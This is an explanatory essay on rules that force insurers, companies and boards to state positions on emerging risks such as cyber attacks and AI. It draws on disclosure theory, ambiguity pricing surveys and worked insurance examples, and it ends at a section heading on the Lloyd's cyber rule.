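# Rules That Force Institutions to Take Explicit Positions on Emerging Risks

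## What the rules require and the two claims made about them

Governments, supervisors and stock exchanges sometimes respond to a new risk by requiring institutions to state a position on it, while letting them choose what that position is. Under such rules, an insurer must state in each policy whether it covers damage from a computer attack, a listed company must publish the risks to its business, and a board must follow a code of conduct or publicly explain why it does not. Authorities have applied them to earthquakes, terrorism and computer attacks, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect the rules to make institutions study the risk and prepare for it, while critics expect institutions to disclaim the risk and leave it with someone else.

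### A fire under a silent policy

Insurance shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose that malware enters a factory's control system and shuts off the cooling of a furnace, and the building burns down. The owner has a property policy, under which the insurer collects a yearly premium and promises to pay for damage up to a stated limit. The policy covers "all risks", so the insurer must pay for any physical damage unless an exclusion applies, meaning a clause that removes a certain cause or kind of loss from the cover. The policy has exclusions for war and for wear and tear, but none for computer attacks. The owner argues that this fire is covered like any other. The insurer replies that it never meant to insure computer attacks and never charged for them.

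The owner has silent cover, which is possible cover under a policy that neither expressly covers nor excludes the risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, calls this non-affirmative cover. Affirmative cover is cover that a policy grants expressly. The Authority's definition of cyber risk includes accidents as well as attacks, so a botched software update that started the same fire would raise the same question. To remove the doubt, an insurer adds an endorsement, a clause that changes a standard policy. The endorsement may cover the risk, exclude it, or exclude it in general but restore part of the cover, for example for fire damage that follows from a computer failure. Insurers call the restored part a write-back.

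Insurers leave such gaps open partly because their staff consider the risk small. In interviews for the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Cyber underwriting risk* (2016), a letter to insurers' chief executives, aviation underwriters argued that the danger was zero or minimal. Property underwriters conceded that attacks on industrial targets could cause many claims at once, yet few of them used exclusions. An insurer that is alone in excluding the risk may also lose customers to rivals. In the survey for the Authority's second letter, *Cyber underwriting risk* (2019), firms named pressure from brokers, who shop for cover on customers' behalf, among the main obstacles to managing the risk. The same firms had little idea how much of the risk they had covered. Their estimates of silent exposure in property and some other lines ranged from zero to the full limits of their policies. Differences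 between their portfolios may explain some of that spread, but the supervisor thought that much of it came from differences in how firms perceived the risk.

Insurers ought to worry about accumulation, the chance that one event causes losses under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories, each with a 1-in-200 chance every year of a fire that costs $10 million. It expects five fires a year, or $50 million in claims, which a premium of $50,000 per factory covers. If the fires are independent of one another, a once-in-200-years bad year brings about twelve fires and costs $120 million. If instead all the factories run the same control software, and a single piece of malware burns either all of them or none, the chance of fire at each factory and the expected yearly cost stay the same, but the once-in-200-years event costs $10 billion. Insurers pass part of their large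 losses on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but only where the reinsurance contract covers the cause of the loss. In 2016 the Prudential Regulation Authority could not establish that reinsurers had priced silent cyber losses into their contracts or managed them in any other way. An insurer that loses a coverage dispute with the factory owner and then another with its reinsurer bears the whole loss.

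When a policy doesn't mention a risk, the customer can get cover for it without paying extra. By 2015 Lloyd's, the London market in which many separate insurers do business, was worried about cyber cover that insurers gave away free inside standard policies, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The management of cyber underwriting risk*. The customer's claim to such cover may even strengthen over time. The supervisor observed in 2016 that the more publicity computer attacks receive, the harder it is for an insurer to argue that an "all risks" policy was never intended to cover them. But the customer finds out whether the policy pays only after a loss, and perhaps after a lawsuit. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that the research organisation RAND makes the same judgement about AI, that silence keeps payment possible but makes a dispute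 more likely.

Supervisors are mainly concerned with solvency, an insurer's ability to pay all its claims, and an exposure that nobody has counted threatens it. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects boards to see stress tests of cyber losses at return periods of up to 1 in 200 years. It also wants customers to know what cover they hold. It does not set prices or design products, and it lists "robust wording exclusions" among the remedies that a firm may choose. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, American state regulators also monitor solvency and consumer protection, and do not generally direct which risks the industry takes on. An insurer that refuses to cover the factory fire removes that threat to its solvency.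 A supervisor that gives more weight to the factory owner has some reason to allow policies that don't address the risk, because an insurer required to take a position may exclude it.

### Four kinds of rule

An affirm-or-exclude rule requires every insurance policy to state whether it covers a named risk, and either answer complies. Lloyd's (2019) imposed one for cyber losses, so the factory's insurer may cover or exclude those losses but can no longer leave the question open.

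A must-offer rule goes further, because the insurer can no longer refuse to offer cover. California requires home insurers to offer earthquake cover, which the homeowner may decline.

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information about a risk, but not to reduce it. Companies listed in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. A company that owned the factory could comply by reporting that its control systems are vulnerable, without fixing them.

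Under a comply-or-explain code, a company must either follow each provision or publicly explain why it doesn't. The model is the British Cadbury code of 1992. One of its recommendations was that boards set up audit committees of outside directors, and a listed company without one had to give its reasons.

Each of these rules has five parts: who must answer, what risk they must address, which answers count, what happens if they don't answer, and who checks compliance.

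| Rule | Who must answer | On what risk | Answers that comply | If nobody answers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm-or-exclude (Lloyd’s, cyber) | Underwriters at Lloyd’s | Losses from cyber events, malicious or accidental | Grant cover or exclude it | The policy counts as non-affirmative and the underwriter must change the wording | Lloyd’s, in its regular oversight |
| Must-offer (California, earthquake) | Home insurers, then the homeowner | Earthquake damage | The insurer must offer; the owner accepts or declines | The owner’s silence counts as a refusal | The state insurance regulator |
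| Disclosure mandate (US annual reports) | Listed companies | Whatever risks matter to investors | Any accurate description | The regulator can demand a correction or bring a case | The securities regulator, and investors who sue |
| Comply-or-explain (Cadbury code) | Boards of listed companies | Departures from good board practice | Follow the provision or give reasons | The company breaks the stock exchange’s listing rules | The exchange checks that a statement exists; shareholders judge it |

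How a rule treats silence can matter more than which answers it allows. If silence counts as cover, the insurer pays for losses that occur before it states a position, which gives it a strong reason to state one, whereas the customer bears those losses if silence counts as a refusal. Lloyd's came close to treating silence as cover in one part of its rule. Where local law forbids a change of wording, insurers must assume the policy grants cover when they add up their exposure, though courts still decide what the policy pays.

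Even a rule that permits either of two answers can favour the one with wording ready to copy, which may take far less effort. The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body of the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, had already published several model exclusions when it wrote in *The Challenges of Affirmative Cyber Language* (2019) that affirmative wording "presents significant difficulties".

Some rules require institutions to give a number rather than a yes or no. The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A company can often meet a disclosure mandate with boilerplate that tells the reader nothing specific about that company, but an insurer that must price a described attack has to calculate something, even if it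 does so badly.

### Preparation and displacement

The preparation claim is that such a rule leads institutions, or the people who depend on them, to take more measurable action before a disaster than they otherwise would. Safer practice, priced cover, capital and emergency plans all count. In the factory example, the reasoning is that the insurer must answer, so somebody has to examine the risk. If the insurer answers yes, it has to set a price, so it asks how the factory protects its control system. A factory with better protection pays less, so the owner improves it.

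There is encouraging precedent for the later steps in that chain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists responded to rising premiums in the 1970s. They pooled confidential claims, drew recommended practices from them, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The paper's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and operating theatres changed in other ways over those twenty years, so pooled claims may not explain the whole fall. The more serious limit here is that these insurers already carried the risk, and no rule had forced them to choose between carrying it and dropping it. Their success therefore cannot tell us how many insurers would carry a risk if a rule made them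 choose.

The displacement claim holds that the rule changes who bears a risk, or where it arises, without reducing it. A blanket exclusion removes a whole category of loss from cover, whatever its size or cause and however careful the customer has been. An insurer can write one in a paragraph without studying the customer's factory. Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced risk, but still call them a market exit “with no clear path to re-entry”. The risk may then shift more than once. CSIS describes AI vendors that cap their liability and so push the remaining risk onto the businesses that use their products, and from those businesses onto consumers.

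The preparation claim is wrong if institutions under the rule study, price and protect against the risk no more than similar institutions outside it. The displacement claim is wrong if cover does not shrink, if customers who lose it in one policy buy it in another, or if the party left with the risk takes steps to reduce it. An owner who knows that no insurer will pay for a furnace fire, for example, has a strong reason to guard the furnace. Both claims can also be true of the same rule. An insurer that excludes the fire protects its capital better, while the owner is left exposed and may not have read the endorsement. Any assessment of a rule therefore needs to specify whose preparation is meant. The claims can both be false if everyone signs a standard clause and carries on as before.

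Four signs help to tell the outcomes apart, and none of them reads itself.

The share of policies that affirm cover is the easiest measure to count. It should hold steady or rise under the preparation claim and fall under the displacement claim. But a policy's label can misrepresent what it covers. The LMA sorts its model cyber clauses into four types: affirmation, affirmation with a limited exclusion, exclusion with a limited write-back, and exclusion. A policy with an exclusion and a write-back for fire would pay to rebuild the factory, but a researcher who filed it under "excluded" would count the owner as having no cover. It is safer to choose a specific loss, such as the furnace fire, and ask which policies would pay for it.

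The next things to check are price and take-up. If 1,000 factories lose silent cover and 900 of them buy separate cyber cover, the rule has mostly turned a hidden risk into a priced one. If only 50 buy it, most of the risk has moved to the factories' owners. A price of zero proves little by itself, because the Prudential Regulation Authority lets an insurer include cyber cover at no extra premium if its board has confirmed a comprehensive assessment of the possible losses.

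Precautions, such as separating the factory's control system from its office network or being able to run the furnace by hand, are the most direct measure of preparation. If these improve only where insurers ask about them, that supports the preparation claim more strongly than a general improvement would.

Last, one can check whether the insurer, the reinsurer, the owner or the taxpayer paid after a disaster. This is the most direct test of displacement, but also the slowest, since it requires a disaster. It also requires an estimate of what the silent policy would have paid. If the owner would have had a 40 percent chance of winning in court, an exclusion takes an expected $4 million from the owner on a $10 million fire, less the legal costs that both sides save. Counting the full $10 million as displaced would assume that the owner was certain to win.

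### The baseline problem

Institutions also exclude and disclose risks when no rule requires it, so an exclusion that appears after a rule was not necessarily caused by the rule.

Insurers sometimes take explicit positions before a rule requires them to. Months before the Lloyd's rule, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that insurers saw little silent cyber exposure in their energy policies, mainly because CL380, a cyber exclusion common in marine insurance, already applied to them. American insurers have been filing AI exclusions without an affirm-or-exclude rule, a pattern that CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal". Some British insurers are instead moving to affirmative AI wording, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, and *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that affirmative AI cover will grow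 as cyber insurance did. If that prediction is right, a rule adopted today could get credit for cover that insurers would have offered anyway.

The remedy is a comparison. Suppose that exclusions rise from 20 to 70 percent of policies in a market that adopts an affirm-or-exclude rule. If they rise from 20 to 60 percent over the same years in a similar market without one, the effect of the rule is

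(70 − 20) − (60 − 20) = 10 percentage points,

and the other 40 points would have come anyway. The arithmetic is easy. Finding the similar market is hard, because the risk that prompts the rule usually alarms everyone at once. Lloyd’s brought its rule in by phases, property policies from January 2020 and the last group, according to Lloyd’s (2022), by July 2021, so that one might compare the lines already under the rule with the lines still waiting. But the underwriters who were waiting knew what was coming, and the supervisor had been pressing all of them since 2016. Whatever they did early to satisfy it would make the measured effect of the rule too small.

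### What each kind of evidence can show

Unlike markets, theory and experiments can hold everything constant except the freedom to stay silent. They can establish that a forced answer changes behaviour, and through which step. Their weakness is that a volunteer choosing between two buttons is in a very different position from an insurer with brokers, reinsurers and a book of old policies.

Case histories show the order of events, including who wrote the exclusion, when, and under whose pressure. They are the best source on whether risk moved, and to whom. But they are a biased sample, because people write histories of the risks that turned into disasters or scandals, and a single history seldom includes a comparison case.

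Statistical studies of disclosure laws are best at estimating what would have happened without the law, because a law often applies to some firms but not to similar ones. Their estimates are specific to the law and outcome studied, so a fall in reported mine accidents, for example, may not carry over to a risk that has never caused a loss. A disclosure law can also change the data researchers use to judge it, because when firms must report more incidents, the count may rise while the danger falls.

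Counts of what institutions declare dominate the evidence on new risks because they are quick and inexpensive to produce, but they measure only declarations. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coded insurers' public positions on 55 AI threats and warned that their figures describe what insurers claim to cover and do not predict what they would pay. Similarly, a regulator's approval of a filed form permits an insurer to exclude a risk but does not show whether the insurer added the exclusion to a particular policy. RAND, as Hinton notes, had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard AI exclusions available since January 2026.

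## What theory and experiments predict when silence is not allowed

Counting exclusions cannot explain why an insurer stayed silent before a rule required it to take a position. Economists have studied silence since about 1980, mostly by modelling sellers who know more than their buyers. Their basic result suggests that a rule against silence is unnecessary.

### Why silence should count as bad news

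Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any statement afterwards. Grossman's example is a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

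Investors can reason in the same way about a company and its risks. Suppose five companies face the same danger but differ in how well they control it, so they are worth $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. Investors know the five values but cannot tell which company has which. Each company knows its own value and can prove it for free.

1. If all five stay silent, investors pay the average, $60 million, for each. The companies worth $100 million and $80 million gain by publishing.
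2. The three still silent are worth $40 million on average, so the company worth $60 million gains by publishing.
3. The two still silent are worth $30 million on average, so the company worth $40 million publishes.
4. Only the worst company is still silent, and investors now value it correctly at $20 million.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom proves the result for a salesman who holds any number of facts and may make any true statement about them, however vague. Because the salesman can always disclose everything, he never chooses a statement that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low, and since a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, they can never be too high either. The salesman ends up hiding nothing that matters to the purchase.

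If this describes real markets, a law against lying is enough and a disclosure mandate adds nothing, because companies that manage a new risk well would already say so, and investors would already assume the worst about those that stay silent.

### Where unravelling stops

The argument applies only to facts that a seller can prove. Grossman's example is a doctor, who can show where he trained and how many malpractice suits he faces but cannot prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A factory owner can prove that the plant has manual controls, but not that malware will never get in. When quality can't be proved, Grossman's remedy is a warranty. If everyone can see whether a product has failed, the seller of a good product can promise to pay when it does, and buyers should suspect any seller who promises less than full compensation. On this reasoning, a software vendor that caps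 its liability gives customers reason to doubt its software.

Publishing also costs money, because a company may have to pay for an audit or may reveal a weakness to attackers. Suppose it costs each of the five companies $5 million. The company worth $40 million still publishes, since it nets $35 million instead of the $30 million it would get by staying silent along with the worst company. At a cost of $15 million, the outcome depends on what investors expect. If they assume that any silent company is the worst one, the $40 million company publishes, because $25 million is better than $20 million. If they expect it to stay silent, they value silent companies at $30 million, so it does. At any cost above $20 million, full unravelling is impossible.

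*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states that, in general, a disclosure cost prevents unravelling only if some companies would do worse by publishing than by letting investors assume the worst. Small costs matter more when neighbouring cases differ little in value. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the hidden fact is the age of the seller's data. Each extra period of age changes the data's value less than the one before, so any positive cost keeps sellers with the oldest data silent.

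Dye (1985) identified a more serious obstacle for new risks, which is that the buyer may not know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Suppose that only half of all companies have studied the danger, and that the others cannot tell which of the five values is theirs. The ignorant ones are worth $60 million on average and have nothing to publish. Companies that know they are worth $40 million or $20 million can hide among them, and investors will value a silent company at

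(0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ $51 million.

A company that knows it is worth $20 million thus sells for more than twice its value. Investors cannot penalize its silence without also penalizing companies that are silent because they don't know their value, because those companies cannot prove their ignorance. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Since investors don't know when the trading began, the fund can drop its bad early months and present a shorter record.

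Ignorance is a plausible excuse when a risk is emerging, as it was for the British insurers that had little idea of their silent cyber exposure.

Dye's obstacle also means that a disclosure mandate can discourage companies from studying their risks. In the example, a company that investigates its risk can publish good news and hide bad news, so it expects to sell for about $69 million, against $51 million if it stays ignorant. If a law makes every company that has investigated publish the result, investors know that a silent company is ignorant and value it at $60 million. A company that investigates also expects $60 million, so investigating no longer raises its expected sale price. Shavell (1994) made this argument in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. The argument leaves out the most important reason to study a danger, which is to reduce it, but it adds a reason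 to make institutions name a price.

Dye (2015) modelled a seller who owes buyers damages if they discover after the sale that it withheld an estimate. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure, so heavier damages need not bring more disclosure.

The last condition is that readers notice silence and think about it. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller reports that many, choosing the most favourable, and the buyer should assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Even a perfectly suspicious buyer therefore doesn't learn everything the seller knows.

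*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which receivers were less suspicious of silence than unravelling theory assumes. In each round a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If unravelling held, every sender with a number above 1 would report it. Instead, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank. The senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, which suggests they withheld low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high.

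The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Such feedback is scarce for a risk that has rarely or never caused a loss. However, professional investors may be more sceptical than laboratory volunteers.

A disclosure mandate is therefore useful where readers are credulous, if it makes companies say something specific. Boilerplate such as "may be subject to attacks" is true of all five companies, so it is as uninformative to an investor as "between zero and 100 apples" is to someone buying a box of apples.

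### What insurers charge when nobody knows the odds

The unravelling argument depends on somebody knowing how bad the risk is. With an emerging risk, the insurer and the customer may both be guessing. Economists call uncertainty about the probability of a loss ambiguity, and surveys since the late 1980s have measured what insurance professionals charge for it.

In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries to price a warranty on a computer component that costs $100 to repair. The researchers varied the probability of a breakdown, whether that probability was known or ambiguous, and whether components failed independently or all together. The wider survey went to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, and 463 gave valid answers. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives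 the medians for 100,000 insured components, which imply the following prices per $100 of cover.

| Probability of breakdown | Expected loss | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | All together, known | All together, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

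Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, but the differences are large. At a probability of 1 percent, ambiguity roughly doubled the price of insuring against independent failures and multiplied the price for simultaneous failures by nine. Some of the extra charge for independent failures makes sense even for an insurer indifferent to ambiguity, because a wrong estimate would be wrong for all 100,000 components at once. But when the components all fail together, there is only one event to insure, and only the best estimate of its probability should matter to such an insurer. The actuaries were therefore either charging for the ambiguity itself or didn't believe the estimate.

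All six actuaries who refused to insure at all had received the ambiguous version. The effect was also stronger for rarer losses.

Underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, showed the same pattern. Kunreuther and colleagues received 171 questionnaires from 43 companies. One scenario was an underground storage tank leak that would cost $1 million and had a 1 percent probability, giving an expected loss of $10,000. The answers implied an average premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on both the probability and the cost. The average was $24,400 when the cost could be anything from zero to $2 million, $27,000 when experts disagreed widely about the probability, and $32,300 when both were uncertain.

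Each person who helps set a price may add to these charges. For a 35 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, one actuary quoted the expected loss, $35,000, when the probability was known. When it was ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied that by 1.25 and noted "Conf factor". An underwriter who doesn't know about that adjustment may add another. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each added 25 percent, the price would nearly double.

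Reinsurers distinguish between kinds of ignorance. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed reinsurers, but only 9 percent replied, so they also interviewed some. Those interviewed said they would probably write a policy at a higher price when experts disagreed or the risk was merely unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price when they suspected they were missing an important fact or couldn't judge how good their information was.

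A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at American insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for a house that might suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or hurricane. Participants were given estimates of the yearly probability from two modelling firms. In one case both firms estimated 1 percent, in another both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, and in the third one estimated 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent. The average premiums (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) were $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1 percent, $1,596 when they agreed on the range and $1,668 when they disagreed, so ambiguity raised the price by 25 to 30 percent.

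Part of that increase comes from the design. The expected loss is $1,000 when both firms say 1 percent, but the midpoint between 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, which raises the expected loss to $1,250. The researchers adjusted for this but used $1,125. With $1,250, the average premium is 1.28 times the expected loss for both the agreed probability and the agreed range, and 1.33 times for the conflict. The median premiums still differ. Half the participants charged no more than the expected loss when the probability was known, but the median was $250 above the expected loss for a range and $675 above it for a conflict. Insurers seem to dislike ambiguity, but when they receive explicit bounds they charge much less for it than the 1992 survey suggests.

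All the participants thought both firms competent when the firms agreed about house fires, but only 60 percent did when they disagreed. For hurricanes, 52 percent found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. Insurers seem to expect precision only where they have long records, which new risks usually lack.

All these prices are hypothetical. The survey respondents did not risk money, face competitors or have to renew a portfolio, and they could not leave the policy silent. Their answers show how high an insurer's price might go, and from that one can work out what happens when an insurer must take an explicit position.

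### One policy, worked through

Suppose an insurance policy has a $10 million limit and a new risk would cause a loss of that full amount. The yearly probability is between 0.1 and 1 percent, so the expected yearly loss is between $10,000 and $100,000, with a midpoint of $55,000. The customer would pay $40,000 for cover.

A rule now makes the insurer either affirm cover for the risk or exclude it. At a premium of $40,000, an insurer that believes the midpoint estimate loses $15,000 a year on average, and one that dislikes ambiguity will fear a loss nearer $60,000. The customer won't buy at $55,000 or more, so the insurer excludes the risk. A lower limit doesn't help if the customer's offer shrinks in proportion, because expected claims shrink too and the premium still doesn't cover them.

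The exclusion does cost the customer something. Suppose the old policy was silent and a court was equally likely to find cover or not. The silent cover was then worth half the expected loss. Before legal costs, that is $27,500 a year at the midpoint and between $5,000 and $50,000 across the range. The insurer charged nothing for it. The exclusion saves the insurer that amount and costs the customer the same, unless competition leads the insurer to return some of the saving through a lower premium. Both sides avoid a lawsuit, and the customer at least knows it isn't covered.

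Now suppose that better data narrow the probability to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The expected loss is then between $20,000 and $30,000, so even an insurer that assumes the worst can sell at any price between $30,000 and $40,000. If the data instead narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 0.9 percent, the exclusion would stand. Either way, somebody must collect the data, and an insurer that excludes the risk gets no claims to learn from.

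Better data are not enough if many policies can lead to claims at the same time. Insurers must hold capital against bad years, and their shareholders expect a return on it. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 of these policies and the probability is 0.3 percent.

- **Independent losses.** The insurer expects three losses a year, or $30 million. A once-in-200-years bad year brings about eight, or $80 million. It needs capital for the extra $50 million, which is $50,000 per policy. At a return of 8 percent a year this costs $4,000, so the insurer can sell for $34,000, and the customer buys.
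- **Simultaneous losses.** One event could trigger all 1,000 policies and cost $10 billion. Suppose that the insurer holds $500,000 of capital per policy, which would pay for only a twentieth of that. The capital costs $40,000 a year, and with expected losses of $30,000 the premium must be at least $70,000. The customer refuses, and the exclusion returns.

In the second case, the cost of capital alone uses up all the customer would pay, so better data cannot make the sale viable. Better data resolve ambiguity but not accumulation, which also arises with AI because many customers depend on the same few models. *Ambiguity and insurance* adds that the two problems can reinforce each other. In its model, an insurer that must keep its risk of ruin low needs, under fairly general conditions, at least as much capital for a more ambiguous set of policies as for a less ambiguous one.

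The actuaries in the warranty survey charged little for simultaneous failures at a known probability, but 100,000 repairs at $100 each come to only $10 million, which a large insurer can pay from ordinary funds.

Someone other than the insurer has to take on the extreme loss. In the example, the insurer can sell a policy only if its capital costs are at most $10,000, which means at most $125,000 of capital per policy. A government could make that possible by paying for losses beyond a fixed total. Kunreuther and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in which the customer pays the first layer of loss, private insurers or a mutual pool (an insurer owned by its customers) pay the second, and the government pays the rest. They cite the pools that insurers formed for American nuclear plants in 1957 as a precedent. The proposed arrangement restores cover and gives the customer an incentive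 to take care, but it moves the worst losses to taxpayers.

Federal rules required American owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay up to $1 million for leaks. Few insurers would offer cover, because nobody could estimate the chance of a leak without regular inspections, and the cost of a bad one was highly uncertain. States provided the cover instead, through funds financed by taxes on petrol distributors and fees from tank owners. Most of the expense fell on people other than the owners, who by one estimate that Kunreuther and colleagues cite paid the equivalent of a tenth of a commercial premium.

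### Penalties for silence and forced choices

When a contract leaves a gap, a court fills it with a default rule, usually the term that most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default" instead, a term that the better-informed party dislikes and can avoid only by revealing what it knows. One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused the miller his lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. A customer who wants to be able to recover unusually large losses must therefore tell the carrier about them in advance, and the carrier can then charge more or take greater care.

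Insurance law has a similar rule. Courts, particularly in the United States, interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer that wrote it. The rule therefore penalizes silence, and insurers can avoid the penalty by writing clearly.

If that pressure were strong enough, supervisors would not have needed to demand clarity. In the worked example, silence costs the insurer $27,500 a year, but an underwriter who considers the risk negligible, as the aviation underwriters did with cyber attacks, expects silence to cost almost nothing. Fear of losing customers to rivals also encourages silence. A rule that applies to all insurers at once removes that fear but doesn't change what underwriters believe about the risk.

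A stronger penalty does not produce cover either. If courts always read silence as cover, silence in the example costs the insurer $55,000 a year instead of $27,500. This doubles the insurer's reason to change the policy, but the exclusion is still the cheapest change. A penalty default can make the insurer tell the customer that there is no cover, so that the customer may look for it elsewhere or take precautions. This benefit is smaller than the preparation claim implies. The penalty default may also put the burden on the wrong party. The insurer knows best what its wording means, but the factory's owner knows best how well the factory protects its controls, and a clear exclusion gives the owner no reason to reveal that.

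Field studies of individuals show that a forced choice can work well or backfire. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American company that had required new employees to state whether they would join its pension savings plan. Three months after they were hired, enrolment among these employees was 28 percentage points higher than among those hired after the company switched to ordinary sign-up. The later group took about 30 months to reach the same pattern of saving. Most of those who had to answer evidently wanted the plan and would otherwise have put off joining. The researchers add that a forced choice suits people who procrastinate and whose needs differ, and that automatic enrolment is better where people understand little about finance.

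Studies of organ donation, by contrast, found no benefit from requiring an answer. *Don't Take 'No' for an Answer* (Kessler and Roth, 2014) examined California's switch from inviting people to register as donors to requiring them to answer yes or no, and found that registrations fell. In an experiment where participants could change their real registration status, requiring an answer did not increase registrations. Participants were also asked whether they would donate the organs of someone who had died. They were more willing if the person had never registered than if the person had answered no.

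If a potential donor has said nothing, a relative can still agree to the donation. Similarly, if an insurance policy is silent on a risk, a judge can still rule that the risk is covered. An explicit refusal or exclusion removes that possibility, so a rule that turns silence into refusals can leave fewer donors, or less cover, than before.

Institutions differ from individuals in ways that weaken both comparisons. An insurer has lawyers and model clauses, and it can quickly give the same answer on thousands of policies. If it stays silent to keep customers, procrastination explains little of its silence. Its answer also determines other people's protection, whereas the new employee was deciding how to save her own money. The pension study is a closer guide to how a homeowner behaves when she must accept or decline an offer of earthquake cover.

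For insurers, the worked example is the better guide. It predicts that under an affirm-or-exclude rule, insurers will exclude risks that are ambiguous or whose losses could accumulate, and offer priced cover where data are good and losses are independent. The Lloyd's rule on cyber losses tests this prediction in a real market.

### Whether cover makes anyone safer

If an insurer affirms cover, preparation depends on whether insured customers take more care than uninsured ones. They may take less, because a customer whose insurer will pay for damage has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

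*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can more than make up for it, because they do much of what a regulator does. They assess how likely harm is and decide which safety measures are worth having. They can charge careful customers less, leave customers with part of each loss, inspect premises, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores a standard. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) collects cases in which insurers did little of this. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), sceptics point to insurers that priced risks too low to win market share, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

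Neither side denies the other's examples, so the dispute is about when each outcome occurs. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. It can reduce harm most where customers took too little care to begin with, perhaps because they expected a government rescue, were overconfident, or could never pay for the damage they might do.

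Inability to pay is the clearest of these. Suppose that a firm with $2 million in assets has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to its neighbours. A precaution that costs $15,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution is worth buying because it would prevent $30,000 a year in expected harm. But the firm cannot lose more than its $2 million, so it would save only $6,000 a year and does not buy the precaution. An insurer that covers the full $10 million would save the whole $30,000 in expected claims, so it could offer a $20,000 discount to any customer that takes the precaution, and the firm would accept.

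The firm, however, has no reason to buy the insurance. Even with the precaution, which costs $15,000, the premium must cover $20,000 of expected claims. Uninsured, the firm expects to lose only $10,000 a year. It will buy cover only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it to, and an affirm-or-exclude rule does not require anyone to buy.

Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate to buy cover. He proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems be required to buy cover for catastrophic losses only, from a single specialised insurer that they would preferably own together. He would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns, because the risk would then stay within the company. A single insurer keeps the full benefit of the safety research it pays for, whereas in a competitive market its rivals would share that benefit. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear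 without government action. The proposal also removes competition, which proponents of insurance usually count on to discipline insurers.

The firm with $2 million in assets also shows that an exclusion can prompt only so much care. An uninsured factory owner has a strong reason to prevent a fire that would destroy only the factory. But if the fire spreads to neighbouring buildings and the damage exceeds everything the owner has, the exclusion leaves the neighbours without payment and gives the owner little reason to prevent the spread.

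## Cyber insurance: the Lloyd's affirm-or-exclude rule and its results

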